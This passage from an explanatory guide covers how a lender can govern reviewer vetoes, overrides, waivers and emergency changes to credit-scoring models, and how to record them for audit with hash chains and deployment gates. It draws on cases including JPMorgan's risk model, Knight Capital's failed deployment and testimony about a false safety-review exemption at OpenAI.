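If each of the invented lender's three reviewers has a veto, they block about 34.3 of the 100 changes staff propose each year, of which 24.4 are sound and 9.9 harmful. An override can allow some of the blocked sound changes to go ahead, but it can also allow harmful ones.

### What overrides gain and cost

Suppose one executive looks at every block and overrides some of them. The results depend on how well the executive can tell sound changes from harmful ones:

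| Blocks that the executive overrides | Overrides a year | Sound changes in use | Harmful changes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.6 | 0.08 |
| Half, at random | 17.2 | 77.8 | 5.0 |
| 60% of those on sound changes and 5% of those on harmful ones | 15.1 | 80.2 | 0.6 |

Random overrides undo much of the reviewers' work. The lender would do better with a single reviewer and no overrides, which would put 81 sound changes and 2 harmful ones into use. Overriding at random is worthwhile only if the harm from a harmful change is less than about 2.5 times the benefit of a sound one. For the more discerning executive, the limit is almost 30 times.

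The two executives differ in what they know about each change before deciding whether to override a block. Both override roughly half of the blocks, so a board that saw only the number of overrides could hardly tell them apart. A quota on overrides wouldn't distinguish them either.

An executive can easily find out how many reviewers objected. When all three judge the same question, a lone objector is usually mistaken, and an executive who overrides only lone objectors gets the same results as a majority vote. Overriding lone objectors would be dangerous at a lender whose reviewers look for different faults. In the earlier example of three specialists, it would raise the number of harmful changes in use from 1.9 to 9.5 a year.

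### Blocks that nobody inside may override

A lender can't give itself permission to break the law, so no executive should be able to override a block for a legal breach. A head of lending who thinks the compliance staff have misread the law can instead appeal to an outside lawyer. The compliance staff would withdraw the block if the lawyer showed that the change was lawful.

A compliance officer who dislikes a product might be tempted to misuse an absolute block by presenting a commercial worry as a legal one, since nobody could overrule it. Requiring the officer to cite a legal provision helps, but sometimes it is unclear how even a clear provision applies to a new kind of model. In those cases the lender could let the chief risk officer decide after reading a written opinion from an outside lawyer.

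The other grounds for a block involve risks that the lender may choose to run for a while, with suitable compensating controls:

| Ground for the block | Who may override it | Controls during the override |
|---|---|---|
| Legal breach | Nobody inside the lender | None would be enough |
| Failed validation | Chief risk officer | The old model scores the applicants for whom the new one failed |
| Unacceptable behaviour in tests | Chief risk officer | Loan officers decide the kinds of case in which the behaviour appeared |
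| Security weakness | Chief risk officer, but nobody while a known attack still works | Security staff watch the route that an attacker might use |
| Use beyond the approved purpose | Chief risk officer, if the new use is lawful | The lender tries the new use on a small number of cases |
| Missing evidence | Chief risk officer | A cap applies to the cases that the evidence doesn't cover |

### Who decides, and what they read first

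The chief risk officer decides on overrides because, unlike the head of lending, they neither propose changes nor earn a bonus from loan volume. Their holiday deputy should be equally independent, so the policy should name someone from outside the business line. Otherwise people will tend to submit urgent requests when the chief risk officer is away, expecting the deputy to be less sceptical.

Before deciding, the chief risk officer should read the block notice, because a summary by the head of lending may leave out unfavorable details. The override request should add the drawbacks of waiting, the alternatives, and the controls that the proposer is willing to accept. The chief risk officer also needs a list of the overrides already in force for the same model, since risks that are tolerable separately may not be when combined.

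A conversation with the validator is worth the half hour it takes, because the validator may know that a narrower version would be acceptable. In Friday's case, the notice already lets the builders resubmit the retrained model without the broker's customers. The validator has two working days to reply to a new submission, so approval might not come until Tuesday, a day after the campaign starts. The chief risk officer could ask for an answer by Monday morning and perhaps avoid an override.

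### How long an override lasts, and who hears of it

Suppose the head of lending wants the broker's customers included anyway. The chief risk officer could allow the new version to approve at most 100 of these customers over the next 30 days, while the builders look for older repayment records.

The cap on loans lets the lender estimate how much it could lose. If each default costs the lender €4,000 and each repaid loan earns about €348, the lender breaks even when 8% of borrowers default. On 100 loans, it would gain about €13,000 at a default rate of 5% and lose about €39,000 at 17%, the top of the range in the block notice. On 1,000 loans, the loss at 17% would be ten times as large.

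A cap on lending does less for applicants. It limits how many people take on loans they can't repay, but it doesn't help those the new version wrongly refuses. The lender could help them by having a loan officer review each of the broker's customers whom the new version rejects but the old one would have accepted.

The override should end when new evidence is due. The older records could arrive within 30 days, so that is a sensible period. A month of clean results from the 100 new borrowers would mean very little, because few of them will have had time to default. When the override ends, the old model should automatically resume scoring the broker's customers. If the override instead continues until somebody objects, the validator has to win the same argument again, against a version that is already in use.

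The validator and the compliance and security staff should hear of the decision, and the reasons for it, the same day. Loan officers need to know which scores to treat with caution. The board can usually wait until its next meeting, but should hear sooner if the possible loss exceeds an amount it has set in advance. Internal audit should receive every decision, because otherwise only the chief risk officer sees them all.

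### Escalation, appeal or waiver

Escalating a dispute to a superior is quick, and it leaves one identifiable person responsible. It works well when both sides agree on the facts but differ over whether the benefit justifies the risk. But the superior may share the proposer's incentives or hear mostly from the more confident speaker. Staff may also stop trying to resolve disputes themselves if they know one executive always says yes.

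A committee is better suited to settling factual disputes, provided some of its members can follow the evidence and took no part in the original decision. But it takes longer to convene, so under the lender's notice, factual appeals go to one outside validator instead. For a large bank with many disputes, a standing committee could be cheaper and would probably decide more consistently.

A waiver is appropriate when a requirement fits the case badly. If the lender's policy demands two years of repayment data from every sales channel, no new broker could ever meet it, however good the model. A waiver makes the exception openly and leaves the rule in place for everyone else. But temporary waivers tend to be extended, and a 90-day waiver that staff renew seven times lasts almost two years. The lender could require a more senior signature for each renewal, and rewrite the rule if it has to keep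 waiving it.

### Waivers in US federal agencies

The US government sets out a detailed waiver procedure in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued the memorandum, and the AGORA database of AI policies lists it as enacted on 3 April 2025. It replaced a 2024 memorandum that was about a year old, so an agency should check for a successor before relying on the details.

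The procedure concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as decisions about access to credit. Agencies must follow minimum practices for these systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and, where appropriate, a chance for people to appeal. An agency must safely stop using a system that does not comply. The memorandum excludes national security systems, and the minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

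Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific system, in coordination with other officials. The officer must first determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. This determination must be based on a risk assessment of that system in its context. Saving money or meeting a launch date does not justify a waiver unless critical operations depend on it.

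The officer must keep a central list of waivers, reassess a waiver if the circumstances change significantly, and certify every year that each is still valid. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, as far as the law allows, or state publicly that it has none.

The officer may not delegate the power to grant, certify or revoke waivers. By contrast, the memorandum requires agencies to enable trained and accountable officials at the lowest appropriate level to accept the risks of AI uses. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign. A lender could similarly assign routine approvals to junior staff and exceptions to senior staff.

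Yearly certification is weaker than an end date. A waiver with an end date lapses if everyone forgets it, but it is less clear what happens to a federal waiver if the officer misses a certification. The officer also has a reason to grant waivers, much as the head of lending would, because the job includes promoting AI adoption. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the memorandum redefined chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The reports to OMB and the public summaries give outsiders some means of noticing if an officer grants too many waivers.

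An agency can also avoid the minimum practices without a waiver. An official can determine in writing that a system presumed to be high-impact is not, though the chief AI officer may reverse that determination at any time. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible. The memorandum sets no figures for "limited", so a lender that borrowed the idea should set its own limits, such as 2% of applicants for eight weeks.

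### Urgent use before validation

US banking supervisors take a looser approach. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies accepts the use of a model before validation when the need is urgent, with its limitations disclosed and controls in place. The agencies don't define an urgent need, name who decides or set a deadline for validation. They do say that documentation helps track exceptions.

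This flexibility is reasonable for guidance that covers very different banks, but each bank's own policy has to fill the gaps. A head of lending will regard most campaigns as urgent. The bank could accept urgency only when waiting would cause a loss the business could not have avoided by submitting the change earlier. Friday's request would probably fail that test, since somebody chose the campaign's start date.

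Using a model after the validator has objected also differs from using it before the validator has examined it, when nobody knows whether it has a serious fault. An objection means that the validator has found such a fault or found that essential evidence is missing. The head of lending could argue that Friday's validation is only unfinished, because the block is based on missing evidence. Accepting that argument would turn an override into a routine exception and remove the need to answer the validator's objection. The lender's policy should therefore treat any use of a blocked version as an override, whatever work remains.

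### Emergency changes

Sometimes the system in use is already doing harm. Suppose a fault in the lender's live model makes it mishandle 50 applications an hour, and a proper review of the repair would take six hours. If the lender waits for the review, 300 applications will be mishandled. If the repair goes live at once and works, none will be, but a bad repair might cause 200 to be mishandled every hour until the review catches it, or 1,200 in all. Immediate repair results in fewer mishandled applications on average as long as the chance of a bad repair is below 25%.

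Returning to the previous version is often safer than rushing a repair, because staff know how that version behaves. When this isn't possible, the emergency change should do no more than stop the harm. Any improvements the builder wants to add should wait for normal approval. Someone other than the builder should authorise the repair, even if that means waking a manager.

The validator should then review the change on the next working day, on the same grounds as any other change. The change will already be running by that point, and people are reluctant to remove something that appears to work. The lender could therefore have each emergency change expire after three working days unless the validator approves it or the chief risk officer overrides the validator's objection. If reverting the change would restore the original fault, loan officers may have to decide the affected applications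 by hand.

Frequent emergency changes may mean that the system is fragile or that staff are using the emergency process to skip the queue. Periodically reviewing what these changes contained should show which.

### JPMorgan's risk model

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In January 2012, it held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The bank limited the office's *value at risk*, an estimate of how much it could lose in a day under ordinary conditions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the office exceeded this limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank's limit, and before the end of the month the office adopted a new model for calculating value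 at risk.

The new model halved the calculated risk overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investment site's summary of the investigation. The office was then back within its limit without selling anything. The portfolio later lost more than $6.2 billion, which Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) attributes partly to the new formula.

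The bank's reviewers had approved the model, so this was not a simple bypass. But they approved it with required work outstanding, and the office never automated the calculations as planned. Staff entered figures in spreadsheets by hand. The bank's investigators later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result of that step. When nobody enforces an approval's conditions, the approval has much the same effect as an override, except that nobody has knowingly accepted the risk. If the approval had lapsed when the office missed its deadline for automation, the old model and its warning would have returned.

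The bad model was one failure among several. Another risk measure indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, and a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". By February, the office had also far exceeded a separate group of limits. Its head, Ina Drew, agreed to raise one, writing "I have no memory of this limit" and calling it outdated. She may have been right, but someone who doesn't remember a limit should find out why it exists before raising it.

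Demos, a US think tank critical of the bank, argues that JPMorgan rushed the model into use to stop the warnings, when good practice was to run both models side by side for several months. The office believed the old model overstated its risk, which would have been a legitimate reason to replace it, and a parallel run would have tested that belief. During that run, the bank could have applied its limits to the higher of the two figures, so nobody could end a breach by changing the model.

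JPMorgan conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the office's judgement, execution and escalation in early 2012 had been poor. It was less forthcoming about the model. The bank restored the old version in May 2012 and later told US securities regulators that it had not needed to disclose the switch earlier. According to a press report reproduced by Better Markets, it argued that an "interim change" already reversed by the time of the quarterly filing did not count as a model change. By the same logic, the lender's board would never hear of an override that began and ended between two meetings. Reports to the board should therefore include overrides that have already expired.

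### A clearance must come from the person who gives it

An executive can also weaken a review by telling colleagues that it isn't needed. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. Her video deposition was shown on 6 May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit (Peters 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

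Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board, which reviewed it only because she asked.

The New Yorker had reported the dispute a month earlier. According to Gizmodo, the magazine described memos in which the general counsel was "confused where sam got that impression". It also reported that Altman had assured OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, but a director asked for the documents and found that this was wrong. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that the magazine identified the model in Murati's account as GPT-4 Turbo.

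Altman rejected the wider accusation of dishonesty. Under cross-examination, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and answered "I do not think so" when asked whether he had misled people in business (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Neither answer addressed the safety board. Altman's lawyers filed a brief complaining that Musk's lawyer had aired unsubstantiated claims, according to Tech Brew.

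The verdict did not settle the matter, because the jury rejected Musk's case for being filed too late and did not rule on its merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Murati's account is hard to dismiss because she testified under oath and had checked at the time. But she now runs a competitor, and Altman could have misunderstood what the lawyers told him.

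A safeguard against false clearances can work whichever explanation is right. A clearance should count only if it comes directly from the person with authority to give it. The same should apply to an exemption from review. A false claim of exemption is in some ways riskier than a false report of approval, because nobody expects to find a validation report for a change that supposedly didn't need one.

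Suppose the lender's head of lending phones an engineer on Sunday night and says the chief risk officer has agreed to the override. The engineer should wait until the chief risk officer confirms it. The lender can make this easier with a *deployment gate*, software that prevents a change from going into use unless the required approvals are present. The chief risk officer would enter the override from their own account, specifying the one exact version it covers, its limits and its end date. If neither the chief risk officer nor the deputy answers on Sunday, the old model keeps scoring applicants on Monday morning.

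## Recording blocks and overrides for audit

When the chief risk officer overrides the validator's block on Monday, everyone involved knows why. A year later some of them may have left, and an auditor will have only what they wrote down. If they recorded only that the chief risk officer approved the model on 9 March, the auditor could confirm that somebody with authority made a decision, but not whether the chief risk officer had read the validator's objection or whether the model that went live was the one they approved.

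### The fields of a usable record

The lender should use the same form for every block, whether or not an override follows. If it recorded only the overrides that the chief risk officer granted, an auditor could not tell whether they had refused 30 other requests or none. Each field lets the auditor test something:

| Field | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Whether the version in use is the one that people reviewed |
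| Proposer | Whether anyone approved their own change |
| Reviewers | Whether every specialist whom the policy requires took part |
| Ground | Whether the policy lets this person block a change on this ground |
| Evidence seen | Whether the decision-maker had the important facts or only a favourable summary |
| Dissent | Whether the objection reached the decision-maker in the objector's own words |
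| Decision | What the lender permitted, and whether staff went further |
| Overrider's name and authority | Whether this person had the power to override this block on that day |
| Reasons | Whether the decision made sense given what people knew at the time |
| Controls | Whether staff applied the promised safeguards |
| Expiry | Whether the override ended on time |
| Later outcome | Whether the expected benefits and losses appeared |

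The lender should identify each version of the model by a *hash*, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. A name such as "the March model" is not enough, because the builders may have made three that month. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character of the file gives a different one. The lender should compute the hash from the model together with its settings and cut-off score. It should also record a hash of each document that the chief risk officer read, so that an auditor can detect whether someone later replaced a blunt validation report with a gentler one.

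For the retrained model, the record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Personal-loan model 2.0 with its settings and cut-off; hash beginning 7c41e9 |
| Proposer | Head of lending. The lead builder prepared the file |
| Reviewers | The validator blocked the change on Friday 6 March 2026 at 15:10. Compliance and security staff had no objection |
| Ground | Missing evidence on a new group of applicants (block notice attached) |
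| Evidence seen | Block notice, validation report, override request, list of current overrides, and a half-hour call with the validator. The broker's older repayment records had not arrived |
| Dissent | Validator: "Forty loans can't tell us whether these customers default at 1% or 17%. I would release the model without them." |
| Decision | Override granted for this version only |
| Overrider's name and authority | The chief risk officer, by name, under the policy's rule for missing evidence, on Monday 9 March at 08:20 |
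| Reasons | The old model is no better tested on the broker's customers. A loss of about €39,000 on 100 loans, at the top of the validator's range, is affordable. The builders expect the older records within 30 days |
| Controls | At most 100 approvals of the broker's customers. A loan officer reviews each one whom the new version refuses and the old version would have accepted |
| Expiry | End of Tuesday 7 April, or the hundredth approval if that comes first. The old model then scores the broker's customers |
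| Later outcome | Added on 8 April: the lender approved 88 of the broker's customers. Records of 400 earlier customers contain 26 defaults (6.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 9%). The top of the interval is above 8%, so the block stands and the old model has resumed. Next entry due on 8 April 2027, when all 88 loans will have had at least a year to default |

The outcome does not clearly favour either side. The default rate of 6.5% is below the 8% at which the lender loses money, so the loans may well be profitable, but the evidence falls short of what the validator asked for. An auditor can still check that the chief risk officer knew the main facts, limited the possible loss and let the override end on time.

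### Writing the reasons before the outcome

An auditor can't reliably tell from results alone whether an override was sensible. Suppose the lender makes all 100 loans and the true default rate among the broker's customers is indeed 5%. The lender would profit on average, but about one time in 16, bad luck would produce nine or more defaults, enough to cause a loss. If the true rate were 12%, the override would lose money on average but still make a profit about one time in 13.

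People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. The chief risk officer should therefore write down the reasons for the override before it takes effect, and the software should add the date and time. If the override goes badly, nobody will have a stronger motive than the chief risk officer to alter the record by softening the validator's objection or adding a control that never existed, so the chief risk officer should not be able to edit it. They can correct a mistake by adding a new entry, which leaves the original visible.

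Medicines regulators already apply this principle to electronic records. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, a US rule for companies that control access to their own record systems, requires that "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a draft revision of the European rules prepared with an international association of medicines inspectorates, would go further. No user could edit the audit trail, the automatic history of who changed what. Only a system administrator with no part in the manufacturing work could switch the trail off or change the system clock, and doing either would create an entry.

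The lender could divide the writing in the same way. The validator writes the dissent, the chief risk officer writes the reasons, and someone who works for neither of them records the outcome. Internal audit could record the outcome, but someone else would then need to check its entries.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

An *append-only log* accepts new entries but gives users no way to change or delete old ones. This stops the chief risk officer from editing the record, but an administrator who controls the server may be able to alter the stored file directly. A *hash chain* makes such alterations detectable. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash.

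Real hashes are too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. Multiply the previous hash by 13, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 100. Suppose that, unlike in the record above, staff ignored the cap of 100 and approved 137 of the broker's customers:

| Entry | Number in the entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block | 40 loans in the data | 100 × 13 + 40 = 1,340 | 340 |
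| 2. Override | Cap of 100 approvals | 340 × 13 + 100 = 4,520 | 520 |
| 3. Outcome | 137 approvals | 520 × 13 + 137 = 6,897 | 897 |

An administrator now tries to hide the breach by raising the cap in the second entry to 150:

1. If the administrator changes only the cap, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 340 × 13 + 150 = 4,570, and so a hash of 570. The log still has 520.
2. If the administrator also replaces 520 with 570, the third calculation becomes 570 × 13 + 137 = 7,547, which gives 547. The log still has 897.
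3. If the administrator replaces 897 with 547 as well, every calculation in the log is correct again.

The chain by itself therefore reveals only an incomplete forgery. To detect the complete one, the auditor needs a copy of the original final hash, 897, kept where the administrator can't reach it.

The toy rule is also easy to defeat, because a cap of 1,100 gives the same last three digits as a cap of 100. A real hash function such as SHA-256 uses every character of an entry to produce a 64-character hash. Its designers meant to make it impractical to find a second text with the same hash.

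### Lodging the latest hash elsewhere

The lender could send each new hash to its external auditor. A folder that belongs to internal audit would not be enough if the same administrator runs the server it sits on. The lender could also print its latest hash in the signed minutes of each board meeting. The PIC/S draft similarly suggests printing an electronic record's hash on the signature page when someone signs the record by hand.

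An administrator can rewrite, without leaving a sign, anything the lender has added since it last lodged a hash. If the lender lodged one every Friday evening, someone could alter Monday's override until then. Lodging the hash as soon as the chief risk officer signs would close most of that gap. The recipient must keep every hash it receives, with the date, and should never replace one with a "corrected" version.

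An outside copy also reveals whether entries have been deleted from the end of the log. If the administrator deletes the third entry, the first two still form a correct chain, and only the lodged 897 proves that a third existed. When US agencies report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget, the records get some of the same protection, because the agencies can't alter the office's copy.

A hash chain can't detect a false reason. If the chief risk officer falsely claims to have called the validator, the chain will preserve that claim. If staff share passwords, it also can't prove who typed an entry. Nor can it show a decision that nobody entered. If the head of lending privately persuades the validator not to object, there is no block to record, and an auditor would learn of it only by talking to them. An unrecorded release is easier to catch, because the lender can require a record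 before a release goes live.

### Tying the record to the deployment gate

The lender's deployment gate would read the log before it installs anything:

1. A builder submits a version, and the gate computes its hash.
2. The gate looks for that hash in the log and checks that the necessary reviewers have approved it.
3. If a reviewer has blocked the version, the gate looks for an override that the chief risk officer or the deputy entered from their own account and that has not expired.
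4. If anything is missing, the gate refuses the version and logs the attempt.
5. Otherwise the gate installs the version on every server and logs that too.
6. When an override reaches its end date or its limit, the gate returns the affected applicants to the old model.

If a builder makes even a small correction after approval, the new version will have a different hash and the gate will block it. This can be annoying when the correction is trivial, but the gate can't distinguish trivial corrections from serious ones. For routine retraining, the lender can set the gate to accept any version that passes the tests in a plan the validator has already approved.

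Someone must be able to open the gate manually, for example when the log is offline and the live model is causing harm. The lender could require two people who did not build the change to do this together, and could alert internal audit automatically.

Some changes never pass through a gate. The lender might start using the score to set credit-card limits, or a supplier might alter the data the model receives, and the model's hash would stay the same in both cases. The gate would also miss figures that staff type into a spreadsheet, as they did at JPMorgan's chief investment office. An engineer with direct access to a server could bypass the gate, so a separate program should keep comparing what is running with what the lender approved.

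### Knight Capital's eighth server

The US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012 after its staff failed to install new code on one server. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight began adding the code to the eight servers that sent its orders to the market on 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

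The missed server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested it afterwards. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with that setting. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth did not register that it had already completed them and kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

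A record of who had approved the new code would not have revealed the problem, since the new code worked. Finding the problem required comparing the approved code with what each server was running. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted the incident. Checking one server at random would have had a one in eight chance of finding the faulty one, and checking four would have missed it half the time. The lender's gate should therefore compare the hash on every server with the approved hash, and send no applications to a server where they differ.

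Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them. A mismatch alert at the lender should go to a named person who has to respond before scoring continues.

Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. The incoming orders still carried the reused setting, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. The lender's compliance staff have the right to return live scoring to the previous version, and doing so could cause a similar failure if the data or settings had changed since that version was live. The record should name the version to return to, and the builders should test that version with the current settings before the new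 one goes live.

Poor records had already weakened Knight's own reviews. In 2011 its staff concluded that its controls met the SEC's rule, but they documented too little for later reviewers to notice what they had left out. The required written description of the controls was incomplete and partly wrong, so staff spent considerable time correcting it before they could assess anything. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that its controls and procedures did comply. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake. The SEC accepted that the wording was unintentional, but the mistakes show that a signed record may not have been read carefully.

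Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case under that rule (SEC, 2013). Nobody at Knight had tried to block the release, so the case supports checking installations but provides little evidence about vetoes.

### Coding output overrides

Loan officers override individual model results far more often than executives override blocks, so lenders record these output overrides with short codes. Each code gives the reason for the override and its direction, which is low-side for an approval below the cut-off and high-side for a refusal above it.

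Suppose the invented lender receives 10,000 applications in a quarter, of which 6,000 score above the cut-off and 4,000 below it. Loan officers override 400 results, which is 4% of the total:

| Code | Direction | Reason | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Low-side | Documents prove a higher income than the model used | 150 |
| L2 | Low-side | Good repayment record as an existing customer | 60 |
| L3 | Low-side | Review that an override of a block requires | 40 |
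| L9 | Low-side | Other, with a written explanation | 50 |
| H1 | High-side | Signs of fraud | 55 |
| H2 | High-side | Debts that the model did not count | 35 |
| H9 | High-side | Other, with a written explanation | 10 |

The overall override rate of 4% combines two very different rates. Officers approved 300 of the 4,000 applicants below the cut-off (7.5%) but refused only 100 of the 6,000 above it (1.7%). The cut-off is therefore looser in practice than in the lender's policy.

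The reasons also help the lender decide what to do. Half of the low-side overrides correct an income figure, so repairing the income data would probably help more than telling officers to trust the model. One in six is coded "other", which is often enough to justify reading the explanations and perhaps adding a code.

Code L3 covers the loan officers' review of the broker's customers, which is one of the controls on Monday's override. Without a separate code for this review, the board might mistake a planned safeguard for a sudden loss of confidence in the new model. Each entry should also include the model version and the score, because the same score can mean something different after retraining.

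Officers will learn which codes attract questions, and they will use L1 more if nobody queries it. Each L1 entry should therefore identify the document that proves the income. The lender can also compare the codes across groups of applicants. If officers accept a good repayment record as a reason much more often for some groups than for others with similar records, compliance staff should investigate possible discrimination.

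The lender can also check low-side overrides by comparing repayments on those loans with repayments on loans to applicants just above the cut-off. It can't check high-side overrides this way because it never made the loans.

### What different laws require

The rules in force for lending and medicines differ in what people must write down, and none of those below would by itself produce the record that the lender needs:

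| Rules | What they require or advise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| 21 CFR Part 11, section 11.10 (US medicines and other FDA-regulated products) | Time-stamped audit trails that preserve earlier entries | Binding for the electronic records it covers |
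| EU Annex 11 (medicines) | An audit trail where the risk justifies one, and a reason for each change to important data | The 2011 version still applies |
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Documentation can support the tracking of recommendations, responses and exceptions | Not binding |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025). It now starts in December 2027 for credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

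Even then, the rules may not cover an older system. Under the European Union regulation that changed the dates, they cover a private lender's system already in service only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A lender with an old scoring model would therefore have a reason to describe each later retraining as minor. A full record of versions and reversed decisions would let an auditor challenge that description.

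Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, logs must help identify situations that could make an AI system dangerous or amount to a "substantial modification" (*Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text). The Act does not list the specific data to record, according to *Record-keeping*, a technical guide from aai-institute. Article 12 covers events in the system, so a lender could comply without recording why its chief risk officer overrode a validator.

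A company that develops a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a manufacturer's unfinished guide, gives the same minimum for a company that uses someone else's system. Six months is too short to judge a lending decision, since many borrowers who later default will still be paying. The lender should keep its records at least until the loans have ended and the time for legal claims has passed.

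The medicines rules come closer to what an auditor of overrides needs. Section 11.10 requires companies to let only authorised people take actions such as signing a record, and to hold individuals accountable for what they sign. The audit trail must include the date and time of each entry and last at least as long as the record it describes, but the section does not require a reason for each entry.

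The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) calls for a reason when someone changes or deletes data that matter for manufacturing quality. Companies should also review their audit trails regularly and follow a defined procedure when they change the system itself. However, they need only consider having an audit trail, based on a risk assessment.

The PIC/S draft would remove most of that discretion. Systems would automatically record who changed what and when, and prompt users for a reason when they make the change. Someone not directly involved in the work would review the audit trail. Companies would also have to look for unapproved changes, for instance by auditing the system's configuration, a check that Knight lacked.

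The draft would also restrict conditional approvals, in which a company starts using a system before it has fixed every fault. The company would have to document an assessment that the remaining faults could not affect patients, product quality or data, state the condition in the validation report, and follow up the unfinished work closely. A similar rule could be useful in banking, since JPMorgan's reviewers approved a risk model with work outstanding and the bank never finished that work.

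Companies can't yet rely on the draft. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* described the revision as still in progress.

US banks have the most freedom in how they keep these records. Besides exception tracking, the Federal Reserve guidance describes an inventory of the models a bank is using or developing, with enough information to understand their risks. A bank could add current overrides to that inventory, so anyone who looks up a model can see which objections remain open.

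### What records cost

Writing the records takes little time. In the earlier example, the lender's specialists block about 16 changes a year if each has a veto on their own subject. At an hour per record, that is two working days a year. The larger drawbacks come from who might read the records later.

A rejected applicant who sues the lender might obtain the record and learn that the validator had warned about the model. In many countries a company may keep confidential advice from its lawyers out of court. It can lose this protection, known as *legal privilege*, by circulating the advice widely, so the lender should keep the legal advice in a restricted file. The main record can still state the legal provision, the feature that might breach it and the decision. Marking the whole record as privileged would make it hard for auditors to use, and copying a lawyer into an ordinary business document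 generally doesn't protect it.

Security staff have a different reason for secrecy. When they block a change because of a security weakness, the record has to include a description of the possible attack, which an attacker could use. The lender can store the details in a separate file and put only the file's hash in the log. An auditor with permission to open the file can then use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it.

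The same method helps with personal data. EU law sometimes gives people the right to have their data erased, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. If the log contains only a hash of the separate file, the lender can erase the file without breaking the chain. The software should add a long random number to the file before computing the hash. Otherwise, someone could guess a name and date of birth and check whether they produce the same hash. The lender must erase the random number along with the file.

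Defensive writing is the hardest drawback of these records to control. A validator who fears blame may object to every change in vague terms, so that some warning is on file whatever happens. A chief risk officer who fears a lawsuit may write "risks considered and accepted" and discuss the real reasons by phone. An auditor would learn almost nothing from either record, though both would look complete.

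Specific fields make this harder. The validator has to cite a number, a test or a missing document, and the chief risk officer has to estimate the possible loss and explain why the alternatives are worse. If an entry lacks these, the lender can return it before the gate accepts it. But staff will write candidly only if they have seen colleagues keep their bonuses after admitting uncertainty and turning out to be wrong.

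## Checking whether the veto works

An auditor who finds every record complete still doesn't know whether the veto prevents any harm. The lender's board will probably ask for a few figures each quarter, and each of them can look good for a bad reason:

| Figure | What the board might conclude | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers block fewer changes than last year | Builders submit better work | Reviewers sign files unread, or builders call risky changes minor |
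| Executives override few blocks | Executives respect the reviewers | Reviewers block only what the executives already dislike |
| The average decision takes two days | Review is prompt | The slowest cases are still open, so the average leaves them out |
| No expired waiver is still in use | Exceptions end on time | Staff renew every waiver the day before it ends |
| No approved change has failed | Reviewers catch the harmful changes | Borrowers have not yet had time to default |

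### Counting blocks and overrides

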